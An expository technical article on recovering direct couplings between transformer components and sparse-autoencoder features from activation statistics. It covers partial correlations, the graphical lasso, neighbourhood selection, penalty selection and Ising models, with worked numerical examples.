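# Recovering direct interactions among neural network components from co-activation statistics

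## Correlation, direct coupling and causal influence between network components

Anyone who runs a neural network can record the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. These recordings show many parts of the network active at the same time. For example, a part that responds to words for hunger may be active in the same sentences as a part that responds to words for eating. One may act on the other, or both may respond to the topic of the text. Protein scientists and neuroscientists faced the same problem long ago and fitted statistical models meant to separate direct from indirect dependence. Since 2026, researchers have fitted such models to the internal activity of language models, hoping to learn which parts act directly on which others without intervening on every part.

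### Components and recordings

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. From the last layer it computes a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Neither part replaces the vector that comes in. Each computes an update and adds it on. The running sum is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

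$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention update is in. The stream at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that earlier parts have added. One consequence matters a good deal for what follows: a part in layer 3 can act directly on a part in layer 20, because the sum carries its contribution past all the layers between.

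An attention module has several heads that run in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights to positions in the text, gathers information from the heavily weighted ones and adds the result to the stream at the current token. The MLP treats each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and projects the list back down. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron.

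Neurons are awkward units to study, since a single neuron often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes a long vector $z$ of feature activations, its decoder turns $z$ into a reconstruction $\hat h$, and training minimises

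$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, with a strength set by $\lambda$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as words ending in "-self". The dictionaries are large. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) used SAEs with 32,768 features per layer on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has only 768 dimensions. The reconstruction is never perfect, so the features always leave out some of the information the model uses.

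Here, "component" means a neuron, an attention head, the output of an MLP layer, or an SAE feature. A researcher runs text through the model and saves the components' activations in a table with one column per component and one row per observation.

Researchers differ in what they count as a row. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, treat each token of a single prompt as an observation. Yin and colleagues average each feature over all the tokens of a sentence, so each row is a sentence. Suppose one feature fires on the word "hungry" and another on "himself", four words later. The two features are active in the same row if rows are sentences, but in different rows if rows are tokens.

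### Three relations between two components

**Correlation** is the loosest relation. Two components correlate when their activations rise and fall together across the rows. Computing their correlation requires only their two columns. Deng and colleagues build a graph from correlations, drawing an arrow from a feature in one layer to a feature in the next whenever their correlation across the prompt exceeds 0.9.

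A **coupling** is a fitted parameter for the dependence between two components with all the other measured components held fixed. For continuous activations the usual measure is the partial correlation, and for on-off activity it is a parameter of the Ising model, a probability model borrowed from physics. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, fit an Ising model to SAE features and describe its couplings as "direct" interactions, meaning what remains after conditioning on the rest of the population. A coupling always depends on which components are measured, and it may disappear when another component is added.

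There is a **causal edge** from A to C if changing A would change C by a route that passes through no other component in the chosen set. This definition concerns how the network would respond to a change, even one that never occurred in the recordings. Causal edges too are relative to the chosen set, because excluding the components between A and C from the set makes an indirect route direct by definition.

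Neuroscientists similarly distinguish functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between two neural systems, from effective connectivity, the influence of one on the other (*Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*).

Two components can be strongly correlated without being directly coupled. Suppose three on-off components form a chain, A to B to C. A is on for half of all tokens, B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time, with the two kinds of mismatch independent. Then C matches A on 82% of tokens (0.9 × 0.9 when both links match, plus 0.1 × 0.1 when neither does), even though no edge connects them. But among tokens where B is on, C is on 90% of the time whether A is on or off, so knowing A doesn't help predict C. A and C are independent once B is held fixed, so the coupling between them is zero.

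A common cause can also make A and C correlate when neither acts on the other. Suppose B drives both A and C, and each matches B on 90% of tokens. A and C again agree on 82% of tokens, and the dependence again vanishes when B is held fixed. The chain and the common cause produce the same table, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them. Estimating direct couplings removes the false link between A and C but does not show the direction of the remaining links. In a transformer, the order of computation helps determine direction, because a later layer cannot act on an earlier one within a single pass.

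*Identification of direct residue contacts in protein-protein interaction by message passing* (Weigt, White and colleagues, 2009) explains that if position *i* in a protein is coupled to *j*, and *j* to *k*, then *i* and *k* also correlate. Many weak paths between two positions can also add up to a strong correlation, even when none of the paths contains a strong direct link. Keeping only the most strongly correlated pairs therefore doesn't reliably exclude indirect ones. For neurons, *From correlation to causation* notes that shared input can make two nodes correlate without an anatomical link, and *Super-Selective Reconstruction of Causal and Direct Connectivity* sorts links into causal ones, indirect ones that run through other neurons, and "apparent" ones due to common input.

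### Why infer edges from recordings at all

Experiments on brains and protein families are slow, and some are impossible. In a language model, anyone with the weights can change any component and observe the effect, so inferring interactions from statistics needs a justification.

The main reason to record activations rather than test each pair of components separately is that there are so many pairs. Between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with the SAEs that Yin and colleagues used, there are 32,768 × 32,768 candidate edges, a little over a billion. At a thousand tests per second, testing them all would take about twelve days for one pair of layers and one prompt. Recording needs only one forward pass per input, which provides data on every pair.

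This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the statistical approach, because researchers now rarely test edges one at a time. Edge attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, estimates the effect of every edge on the output from two forward passes and one backward pass. Recording activations takes little compute, but the compute needed for the regression that Yin and colleagues run between two layers grows with the square of the dictionary size. On 17 small test cases, their method took 16.3 seconds on average, against 33.7 seconds for edge attribution patching and 49.1 for a more accurate variant. That two- or threefold saving is useful, but far smaller than the difference between one pass and a billion. The gap was wider on a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the regression took 107 seconds to select the features that matter for a classifier and a method based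 on interventions took 908.

Recorded activations can also reveal links that nobody thought to look for. An intervention experiment requires choosing a behaviour, a measure of that behaviour and usually a pair of prompts, while recordings can be analysed without making these choices. However, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that activations on natural text do not in general determine what an intervention will do.

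### Activation patching

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run and measures what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one component's activation with the saved value and letting the rest of the computation proceed. If the model becomes less likely to answer "Rome" and more likely to answer "Paris", that component carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The experiment takes two prompts and three forward passes, including an ordinary run of the Colosseum prompt for comparison, according to *PatchLens* (2026).

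In the notation of Barez and colleagues, the effect of a component $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S\leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement value and $M$ is a measure of the output, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris". To study two components instead of a component and the output, one patches A and reads off the change in C. That change includes whatever travels from A to C by way of B. Isolating the direct part takes a refinement called path patching, which alters A's value only along the route to C.

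Any coupling has to be judged against the causal evidence from patching, but a patch with no effect is weak evidence that no edge exists. Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts above are English sentences about where a landmark is, so a component that handles English, or the idea of location, will show no effect. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that is active only when A and B both are. If everything works at first, corrupting either A or B makes C fail. If both start out corrupted, restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting one alone has no effect, but restoring one alone activates C.

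### From a coupling to a causal edge

Nobody fits couplings to a network out of interest in couplings alone. The hope is that they reveal how the network computes, and the reasoning behind that hope can be set out as an argument:

1. Every common cause of the measured components is itself among the measured components.
2. The statistical model fits the variables.
3. There are enough effectively independent samples to estimate it.
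4. A dependence between two components that remains with all the others held fixed corresponds to a step of computation between them.
5. Therefore, a nonzero coupling between two components marks a causal edge.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A method may do well in one field because that field satisfies a premise that another does not, so the evidence from proteins, nerve cells and language models should be checked against each premise separately.

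Weigt and colleagues assumed something close to the first premise, that the direct interactions in their set generate all the correlations they detect. In practice, no study of a language model includes all the values the premise calls for, even though every value inside the model is available. A study of SAE features, for example, leaves out the SAE's reconstruction error and usually most of the layers. Yin and colleagues state that the premise holds only approximately in transformers, and they decline to use the theorems that depend on it.

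They also acknowledge that their model is linear, while transformers are not. The model includes a noise term, although a transformer gives the same activations every time it runs the same prompt. The regression treats the error of its linear approximation as noise. Bhalla and colleagues simplify differently. Their Ising model records only whether a feature is on, not how strongly it fires, and allows dependence only between pairs of features.

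One problem with the third premise is that there may be too few data for the number of quantities being estimated. Yin and colleagues had 8,551 sentences from which to fit up to 32,768 coefficients for each feature in the next layer. This is possible only because their method penalises nonzero coefficients, which in effect assumes that most of the true ones are zero. Deng and colleagues computed their correlations within prompts of a few dozen tokens. The word "effectively" in the premise also matters, because neighbouring tokens share a sentence and a topic. A million tokens of text are therefore equivalent to fewer than a million independent observations, by an amount that depends on the text.

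The fourth premise would remain in doubt even with unlimited data and a perfect model. SAE features for the days of the week, for example, divide up a single concept. Bhalla and colleagues expect strong negative couplings among such features, because when one fires the others don't. But the encoder computes all of these features from the same vector at the same time, so none of them can act on another. The couplings are real, but they aren't steps of computation. They are still useful for finding features that belong together, which is what Bhalla and colleagues wanted them for.

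Holding other components fixed can even create a dependence. Suppose A and C are unrelated, and B is on exactly when A or C (or both) is on. Among the tokens where B is on, if A is off, C must be on. A and C are then coupled, though neither acts on the other and nothing acts on both.

A case from GPT-2 small shows how hard it can be to tell which premise has failed. Yin and colleagues found a link from a "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11 to a "-self" feature in layer 12. The link survived a regression that included the other layer 11 features, so it is more than a raw correlation. They still call it spurious and suggest that the two concepts often appear in the same sentence in the training data. They may well be right, but they base this on what the two features seem to mean to a human reader, and a model may compute things that make no sense to people. Patching the first feature and measuring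 the effect on the second would be a better test.

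## Partial correlations and sparse precision matrices

The most direct way to estimate couplings between continuous activations is to compute their covariance matrix and invert it. If the variables are Gaussian and the data unlimited, an entry of the inverse is zero exactly when the two components are independent given all the others. But activations in a language model are not Gaussian, and researchers often have fewer observations than components, so most of the statistical work goes into dealing with these two problems.

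### From covariance to partial correlation

The covariance of two components is the average product of their deviations from their means,

$$\Sigma_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)\big],$$

and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds these values for every pair, with the variances on the diagonal. Its inverse, $K=\Sigma^{-1}$, is the precision matrix.

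The partial correlation between $i$ and $j$ is the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of all the other components. One way to get it is to regress $i$ and $j$ separately on everything else and correlate the two sets of residuals. As Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman (2026), in *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models*, point out, the precision matrix gives the same number directly:

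$$r_{ij} = -\frac{K_{ij}}{\sqrt{K_{ii}K_{jj}}}.$$

To see why a zero in $K$ means conditional independence, take Gaussian components with mean zero. Their density is

$$p(x) \propto \exp\Big(-\tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\,x_i x_j\Big).$$

When every component except A and C is fixed, the only term in the exponent that contains both $x_A$ and $x_C$ is $-K_{AC}\,x_A x_C$. If $K_{AC}=0$, the exponent is a function of $x_A$ plus a function of $x_C$, so the density factors into two parts and A and C are independent given the rest. Otherwise, the mixed term stays and the density doesn't factor. The formula for $r_{ij}$ follows from the same expression. With the rest fixed, A and C follow a two-variable Gaussian whose precision matrix is their 2 × 2 block of $K$, and inverting that block gives a correlation of $-K_{AC}/\sqrt{K_{AA}K_{CC}}$.

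Consider a continuous version of the chain from A to B to C. Each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.8, and A and C correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With all variances equal to 1,

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8&0.64\\0.8&1&0.8\\0.64&0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
K=\begin{pmatrix}2.78&-2.22&0\\-2.22&4.56&-2.22\\0&-2.22&2.78\end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix has no zeros, but its inverse has a zero in the entry for A and C. The partial correlation between A and B is $2.22/\sqrt{2.78\times4.56}$, or about 0.62. This is lower than their ordinary correlation of 0.8 because C also predicts B, which leaves less of B's variation for A to explain.

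The precision matrix also gives regression coefficients: in the best linear prediction of $i$ from all the other components, the coefficient on $j$ is $-K_{ij}/K_{ii}$. In the chain, the coefficients for predicting A are therefore 0.8 on B and zero on C, and those for predicting B are about 0.49 on each neighbour. A researcher can therefore find the zeros of $K$ by running regressions, without inverting the covariance matrix.

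### When the inverse fails

With $n$ observations, the sample covariance matrix $S$ has rank at most $n-1$, so it has no inverse when there are more than $n-1$ components. Yin and colleagues used 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features, so the covariance matrix for one layer has at least 24,218 directions in which the sample does not vary.

Partial correlation estimates are unreliable when observations only slightly outnumber components. For Gaussian data, a partial correlation that controls for $k$ other variables is as noisy as an ordinary correlation computed from $n-k$ observations. With 1,000 observations of 990 components, $k$ is 988, so each estimate is as noisy as an ordinary correlation from 12 observations. Because of sampling noise, inverting a sample covariance matrix also gives no exact zeros, as Epskamp, Waldorp and colleagues (2016) note in *The Gaussian Graphical Model in Cross-sectional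 and Time-series Data*. The resulting graph therefore links every variable to every other.

Near-duplicate components cause problems that more data cannot fix. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.99 and each correlates at 0.5 with C. The partial correlations of A and B with C are then only 0.04, but if B is removed from the set, the value for A and C returns to 0.5. If A and B are exact copies, the covariance matrix is singular. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2006) notes that the distribution then no longer determines a unique set of edges. Transformers also contain exact linear dependencies. Recording the residual stream before and after a layer, along with that layer's two updates, gives a singular matrix no matter how much text is run.

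Psychologists have argued over whether partial correlations discard the variance that many variables share. Forbes and colleagues thought they do. Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, reply that the covariance matrix and its inverse determine each other, so the inverse contains the same information. This is true of the matrix as a whole, but a researcher who draws a graph reads it one pair of variables at a time, and in the example above would conclude that C has almost nothing to do with A or B.

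### Ridge, the graphical lasso and neighbourhood selection

The oldest remedy, ridge regularisation, adds a positive constant $\alpha$ to every diagonal entry of $S$ before inverting, so that the matrix always has an inverse. However, this changes the covariance matrix just as adding independent noise to every component would, and a noisy copy of B no longer accounts for everything that A and C share. With $\alpha=0.1$, the partial correlation between A and C in the chain rises from 0 to 0.11, even with the exact covariances. Ridge also leaves every entry of the estimated precision matrix nonzero, so the researcher still has to decide which ones count as links.

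To get exact zeros, statisticians instead penalise the absolute values of the entries, a penalty called the lasso. Meinshausen and Bühlmann explain that, among penalties that sum the $q$-th powers of the absolute values, only $q=1$ both sets some entries to exactly zero and keeps the problem convex, so a computer can solve it at scale without getting stuck in a local optimum that isn't the global one.

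The **graphical lasso** applies this penalty to the precision matrix. With a single penalty $\lambda$ for all pairs, the objective in Eftekhari, Vega and colleagues (2026), in *The Regularization Parameter*, is

$$\hat\Theta=\underset{\Theta\succ0}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{-\log\det\Theta+\mathrm{tr}(S\Theta)+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}|\Theta_{ij}|\Big\},$$

where $\Theta$ ranges over all valid precision matrices. The first two terms measure how badly a Gaussian with precision matrix $\Theta$ fits the data, and the third charges for every nonzero entry off the diagonal.

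Let $W=\hat\Theta^{-1}$ be the fitted covariance matrix. $W_{ij}$ differs from the sample covariance $S_{ij}$ by exactly $\lambda$ for linked pairs and by at most $\lambda$ for unlinked pairs. A pair therefore has no link if the other links already reproduce its sample covariance to within $\lambda$.

With exact covariances and $\lambda=0.1$, the graphical lasso gets the chain wrong. The fitted covariances of A with B and of B with C shrink from 0.8 to 0.7. With only those two links, the covariance between A and C would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is 0.15 below the true 0.64. This gap exceeds the penalty of 0.1, so the solution includes a link between A and C, with a partial correlation of about 0.10. The same thing happens at every penalty between 0 and 0.6. From 0.6 up to 0.8 the graph is correct, and from 0.8 on it is empty. Theorems that guarantee the right graph exclude cases like this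 by assuming a condition called incoherence, which limits how strongly unlinked pairs depend on linked ones. One practical fix is to delete small entries afterwards, as *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (Loh and Wainwright, 2013) does. This works here because 0.10 is easy to tell from the true links' partial correlations of 0.54.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, made the method practical. Their algorithm cycles through the variables, running a modified lasso regression for each and updating $W$, until $W$ stops changing. A problem with 1,000 variables and about 500,000 parameters took about a minute on the hardware of the time. A precision matrix for one layer of 32,768 SAE features has roughly a thousand times as many parameters.

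The penalty also depends on units. Multiplying one component by 10 divides its off-diagonal precision entries by 10, which reduces the penalty on its links and can change the graph. Activations have no natural scale, so researchers usually standardise them first. Arenaza and colleagues warn that standardising can make the estimate worse when some variables have far more links than others. Their estimator instead penalises partial correlations, which do not depend on scale, and barely shrinks large ones. In their simulations with 256 variables, wherever it found any real links, more than 97% of the links it reported were real. None of the six competing methods beat it on both the share of reported links that were real and the share of real links found.

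**Neighbourhood selection**, the method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, relies on the connection between precision entries and regression coefficients. For each component $a$, it runs one lasso regression on all the others,

$$\hat\theta^{a}=\underset{\theta:\,\theta_a=0}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{\tfrac1n\|X_a-X\theta\|_2^2+\lambda\|\theta\|_1\Big\},$$

where $X_a$ is the column of observations of $a$ and $X$ the whole table. The components with nonzero coefficients are the estimated neighbours of $a$. Since the regressions are separate, they can disagree: B may appear among A's neighbours when A does not appear among B's. The "and" rule draws a link only if both regressions select it, and the "or" rule draws one if either does.

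Neighbourhood selection succeeds on the chain, where the graphical lasso fails. At a comparable penalty of 0.1, the regression for A gives B a coefficient of 0.7. The remainder, A − 0.7B, has a covariance of 0.08 with C, which is below the penalty, so the regression excludes C. Meinshausen and Bühlmann show that the condition their method needs always holds for graphs without loops.

| Estimate from the exact covariances | A–B | A–C |
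|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Partial correlation | 0.62 | 0 |
| Partial correlation, ridge with $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Partial correlation, graphical lasso with $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Neighbourhood selection at a comparable penalty | link | no link |

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also tried the method on a simulated graph with 1,000 variables, 1,747 links and only 600 observations. With penalties set so that both merging rules produced the same number of links, each rule found 1,109 true links and two false ones. The two rules agreed on 907 of the true links. This is impressive, but they had capped the number of links per variable at four. Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models*, point out that hubs, variables with very many links, make it harder for lasso penalties to recover a graph from few samples. A transformer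 could plausibly have hubs, because a component that writes to the residual stream can influence everything in later layers.

Yin and colleagues ran a regression between two layers that resembles half of this procedure, since it predicts features in the later layer from those in the earlier one but not the reverse.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty determines how many links the graph has. Friedman and colleagues fitted the graphical lasso to measurements of 11 signalling proteins in 7,466 cells, using 12 different penalties. One of the resulting graphs agreed with about half of the links, and half of the absent links, in a directed network that biologists had fitted to the same cells. When they used cross-validation to choose the penalty, no penalty scored best, which links all 55 pairs of proteins.

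Cross-validation fits the model with each candidate penalty on, say, nine tenths of the data and scores its predictions on the remaining tenth. The penalty that predicts best is usually too weak for finding links. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove this for a simple case in which only one pair of variables correlates and all the others are independent. As the numbers of observations and variables grow, the probability that the best penalty for prediction selects the wrong neighbours approaches 1. A weak penalty shrinks the one true coefficient less, which improves the predictions. It also lets in noise variables, whose coefficients are too small to harm the predictions much but still appear as links in the graph.

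Researchers use cross-validation anyway. For example, *Prior-Informed Conditional Gaussian Graphical Models* (Mapelli, Massi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to set the penalty strength in a version of neighbourhood selection for 366 blood proteins, with data on 49,129 people from the UK Biobank, and merges the regressions with the "or" rule. Cross-validation and the "or" rule both favour extra links, which may be reasonable when the purpose is to find candidates for further study.

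The extended Bayesian information criterion (extended BIC) charges for each link explicitly. It picks the graph that minimises

$$-2\log L+|E|\log n+4\gamma|E|\log p,$$

where $L$ is the likelihood, $|E|$ the number of links, $p$ the number of variables and $\gamma$ a constant between 0 and 1. The last term makes up for the number of possible graphs, which grows very quickly with $p$. With 600 observations, 1,000 variables and $\gamma=0.5$, each extra link has to raise $2\log L$ by about 20, compared with 6.4 under the ordinary BIC. Eftekhari and colleagues caution that such criteria assume a large sample and may mislead when there are many variables for the number of observations.

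Stability selection estimates a graph from each of many random subsamples and chooses the weakest penalty that keeps disagreement among the graphs below a set limit. It needs the weakest such penalty because a strong enough penalty gives an empty graph every time, which is perfectly stable. For language models, the subsamples should consist of whole documents. If tokens from one document end up in every subsample, a link that reflects only that document's topic will look stable. Cross-validation folds should consist of whole documents for the same reason.

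These approaches all require many fits. Ten folds and 20 candidate penalties already take 200. Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead give a formula that sets $\lambda$ from $n$, $p$ and the variance of each variable. It limits the chance of falsely joining two groups of variables that have no direct or indirect connection in the true graph. For 600 observations of 1,000 standardised variables and a 5% limit, a variable enters a regression only if its covariance with the residual exceeds about 0.22. This guarantee is of little use in a transformer, though. If the true graph is connected, there are no separate groups to join, and the guarantee does not cover false links within the graph. Eftekhari and colleagues derive another closed-form penalty from how much the fit would vary under resampling. In their experiments, it matched the accuracy of cross-validation, identified links better and ran orders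 of magnitude faster.

### Activations that are not Gaussian

A partial correlation exists for any variables with finite variance, but without the Gaussian assumption it measures only linear dependence. For example, if A is symmetric around zero and C is the square of A, their correlation is zero even though A determines C. A partial correlation can also be nonzero when two variables are conditionally independent given the others, and Loh and Wainwright worked out when this happens for binary variables.

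They used the Ising model, which assigns a pattern of zeros and ones the probability

$$P(x)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_s\theta_s x_s+\sum_{(s,t)}\theta_{st}\,x_s x_t\Big),$$

with a field $\theta_s$ for each variable and a coupling $\theta_{st}$ for each link. They set every field to 0.1 and every coupling to 2, and computed the exact inverse covariance for four variables in a chain, 1–2–3–4, and in a loop, where 4 also links back to 1:

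| Pair | Chain: entry of $K$ | Chain: partial correlation | Loop: entry of $K$ | Loop: partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −3.59 | 0.20 | −5.37 | 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | −4.77 | 0.14 | −5.37 | 0.10 |
| 3 and 4 | −3.59 | 0.20 | −5.37 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0 | −5.37 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.003 |
| 2 and 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 | 0.003 |

In the chain, the entries for all three unlinked pairs are exactly zero. In the loop, variables 1 and 3 are also unlinked, but their entry is −0.17.

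This is because a single binary variable has only two states. In the chain, variables 1 and 3 connect only through variable 2. Given variable 2, the expected value of variable 1 takes one of two values, and a straight line passes through any two points, so a linear regression on variable 2 removes the whole dependence. In the loop, variables 1 and 3 connect through both 2 and 4, which have four joint states. A linear function of variables 2 and 4 generally cannot match the expected values in all four states. The regressions for variables 1 and 3 have the same pattern of error across these states, so their residuals correlate.

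The false entry corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.003, compared with 0.10 for the real links. That is too small to detect in a thousand observations, but with a million independent observations the standard error is 0.001, and the false link would pass an ordinary significance test. The example also resembles SAE features if we swap the labels "on" and "off". Each variable is on about 98% of the time, so the swap gives four features that are each active about 2% of the time, with exactly the same covariances.

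Loh and Wainwright prove that the inverse covariance of binary variables is zero for every unlinked pair if the graph consists of fully linked clusters that meet only at single variables. Trees qualify, as do triangles that share a corner. Other graphs have no such guarantee, and for them the graphical lasso will in general fail to find the right links even with unlimited data. A transformer's graph is very unlikely to qualify, because the residual stream connects its components by so many paths.

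Loh and Wainwright showed that adding products of variables can fix this in principle. When they added $x_1x_3$ to the loop as a fifth variable, the entry for 2 and 4 became exactly zero. Their theorem covers any graph. If links are added until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut, and the products of variables within each fully linked cluster are included as extra variables, then pairs that remain unlinked have zeros in the enlarged inverse. But choosing the products this way requires knowing the graph. The alternative is to regress each variable on all products of up to $d$ others, where $d$ is the largest number of neighbours any variable has. Even for $d=2$, 32,768 features have about 537 million pairwise products.

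Continuous activations may depart from the Gaussian less drastically. Meinshausen and Bühlmann added a little heavy-tailed noise to Gaussian data and saw the share of false links under the "or" rule rise only from 0.8% to 1.4%. For larger departures, statisticians use the nonparanormal model, which assumes that each variable becomes Gaussian after its own increasing transformation. Transforming variables one at a time doesn't change which pairs are conditionally independent, so a zero in the precision matrix of the transformed variables still means that the two original variables are conditionally independent given the rest. The researcher doesn't need to know the transformations, because they don't change rank correlations. If Kendall's rank correlation between two variables is $\tau$, their correlation on the Gaussian scale is $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$. The graphical lasso can then use these correlations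 in place of $S$.

SAE features break this assumption too, because no increasing transformation can make a variable Gaussian if it equals zero on 98% of tokens. Models for zero-inflated data handle the zeros separately. Some treat each zero as a hidden Gaussian value that fell below a threshold. Others, called hurdle models, use separate parameters for whether a variable is on and for how strong it is, and they treat a pair as unlinked only if all the pair's parameters are zero. The threshold version suits features whose encoder sets negative values to zero, since the researcher can record the values before the cut-off. But a partial correlation that depends on those negative values reflects information that later layers never receive.

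## Ising models and pseudolikelihood for on-off activity

If activations are zero on most tokens, a researcher can discard their strength and record only whether each component is on or off. The standard model for such data is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms each point up or down. Fitting it exactly is computationally impractical beyond a few dozen components. Pseudolikelihood avoids this problem by fitting one logistic regression per component.

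### The most random distribution with given rates

Many probability distributions over on-off patterns match the same measured firing rates $r_i$ (how often each component is on) and co-firing rates $r_{ij}$ (how often each pair is on together). The maximum-entropy principle picks the most random of these, so that the chosen distribution contains no structure beyond what was measured.

Physicists usually write $s_i=+1$ for on and $s_i=-1$ for off. The averages are then $m_i=2r_i-1$ for a single component and $\chi_{ij}=1-2r_i-2r_j+4r_{ij}$ for the product $s_is_j$. As Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, show, one maximises the entropy $-\sum_s p(s)\ln p(s)$ with a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint: $h_i$ for each average $m_i$, $J_{ij}$ for each $\chi_{ij}$, and $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect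 to $p(s)$ to zero gives

$$-\ln p(s)-1+\eta+\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j=0,$$

and solving for $p(s)$ gives the Ising model,

$$p(s)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i+\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j\Big).$$

A positive field $h_i$ pushes component $i$ towards on, and a negative one pushes it towards off. A positive coupling $J_{ij}$ raises the probability of patterns in which $i$ and $j$ match, and a negative one lowers it. Dividing by the partition function $Z$, the sum of the exponential over all patterns, makes the probabilities sum to 1. The values of $h$ and $J$ are found by requiring the model to reproduce the measured rates. Broderick, Dudík and colleagues (2007), in *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem*, show that this requirement gives the same values as maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

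The derivation shows what follows from choosing to match single and pairwise rates, not that real activity has only pairwise structure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no general reason to ignore the rest of the data. Three components have eight possible patterns and therefore seven free probabilities, but the model has only six parameters (three fields and three couplings). With ten components, it has 55 parameters for 1,023 free probabilities.

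### The forward and inverse problems

The forward problem is to calculate rates and correlations from known fields and couplings. As an example, suppose the earlier chain from A to B to C has on-off components, with both couplings equal to 1 and all fields zero. A pattern's weight includes a factor of $e$ if A matches B and $1/e$ if they differ. So A matches B with probability $e/(e+e^{-1})$, about 0.88, and their correlation is $\tanh 1$, about 0.76. The correlation between A and C is the product of the correlations across the two links, about 0.58, although the coupling between A and C is zero.

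Analyzing recorded activity requires solving the inverse problem, which is to find the fields and couplings from observed patterns. This is difficult because every coupling affects many correlations at once. The usual method is to guess the parameters, compute the rates they imply, adjust the guess and repeat. Each round requires solving the forward problem, which in general means summing over all $2^N$ patterns of $N$ components. The chain has eight patterns, whose weights add up to $Z\approx19.05$. Forty components have about 1.1 trillion patterns, and 300 have more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

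### When a zero coupling means independence

In an Ising model with finite parameters, two components are independent given all the others exactly when their coupling is zero. To see this, fix the other components and consider the four joint states of $i$ and $j$. Everything except the coupling cancels from their log odds ratio:

$$\ln\frac{p(+,+)\,p(-,-)}{p(+,-)\,p(-,+)}=4J_{ij}.$$

The log odds ratio is zero if and only if $i$ and $j$ are independent given the others, which is the pairwise Markov property. A zero in $J$ has this meaning on graphs with loops as well as on trees, unlike a zero in the precision matrix of on-off variables.

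The argument divides by probabilities, so every pattern must have a probability above zero. An Ising model with finite fields and couplings meets this condition, but the data may not. Suppose A, B and C are exact copies, always all on or all off. Given B, both A and C are fixed, so they are conditionally independent. The same holds for the other two pairs, so a graph that links only conditionally dependent pairs would have no links, even though the three components are perfectly dependent. Some SAEs break the condition by design, because they keep exactly $k$ features on for every token. If all but two of the features account for $k-1$ of these, exactly one of the remaining two must be on, whatever the model computes.

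### Zero-one or plus-or-minus-one

Loh and Wainwright coded off as 0 instead of −1. The two versions describe the same distributions, but their parameters differ. Substituting $s_i=2x_i-1$, with $x_i$ equal to 0 or 1, gives the conversion that Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, recommend:

$$\theta_{ij}=4J_{ij},\qquad \theta_i=2h_i-2\sum_{j\ne i}J_{ij},$$

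where $\theta$ marks the 0/1 parameters. In their worked example, two variables are both on in 50% of cases and both off in 14%, with 18% for each mixed state. The coupling is 0.193 in the plus-or-minus-one coding and 0.770 in the 0/1 coding, and the fields are 0.318 and 0.251. In the chain above, the couplings of 1 become 4, and the zero fields become −2 for A and C and −4 for B.

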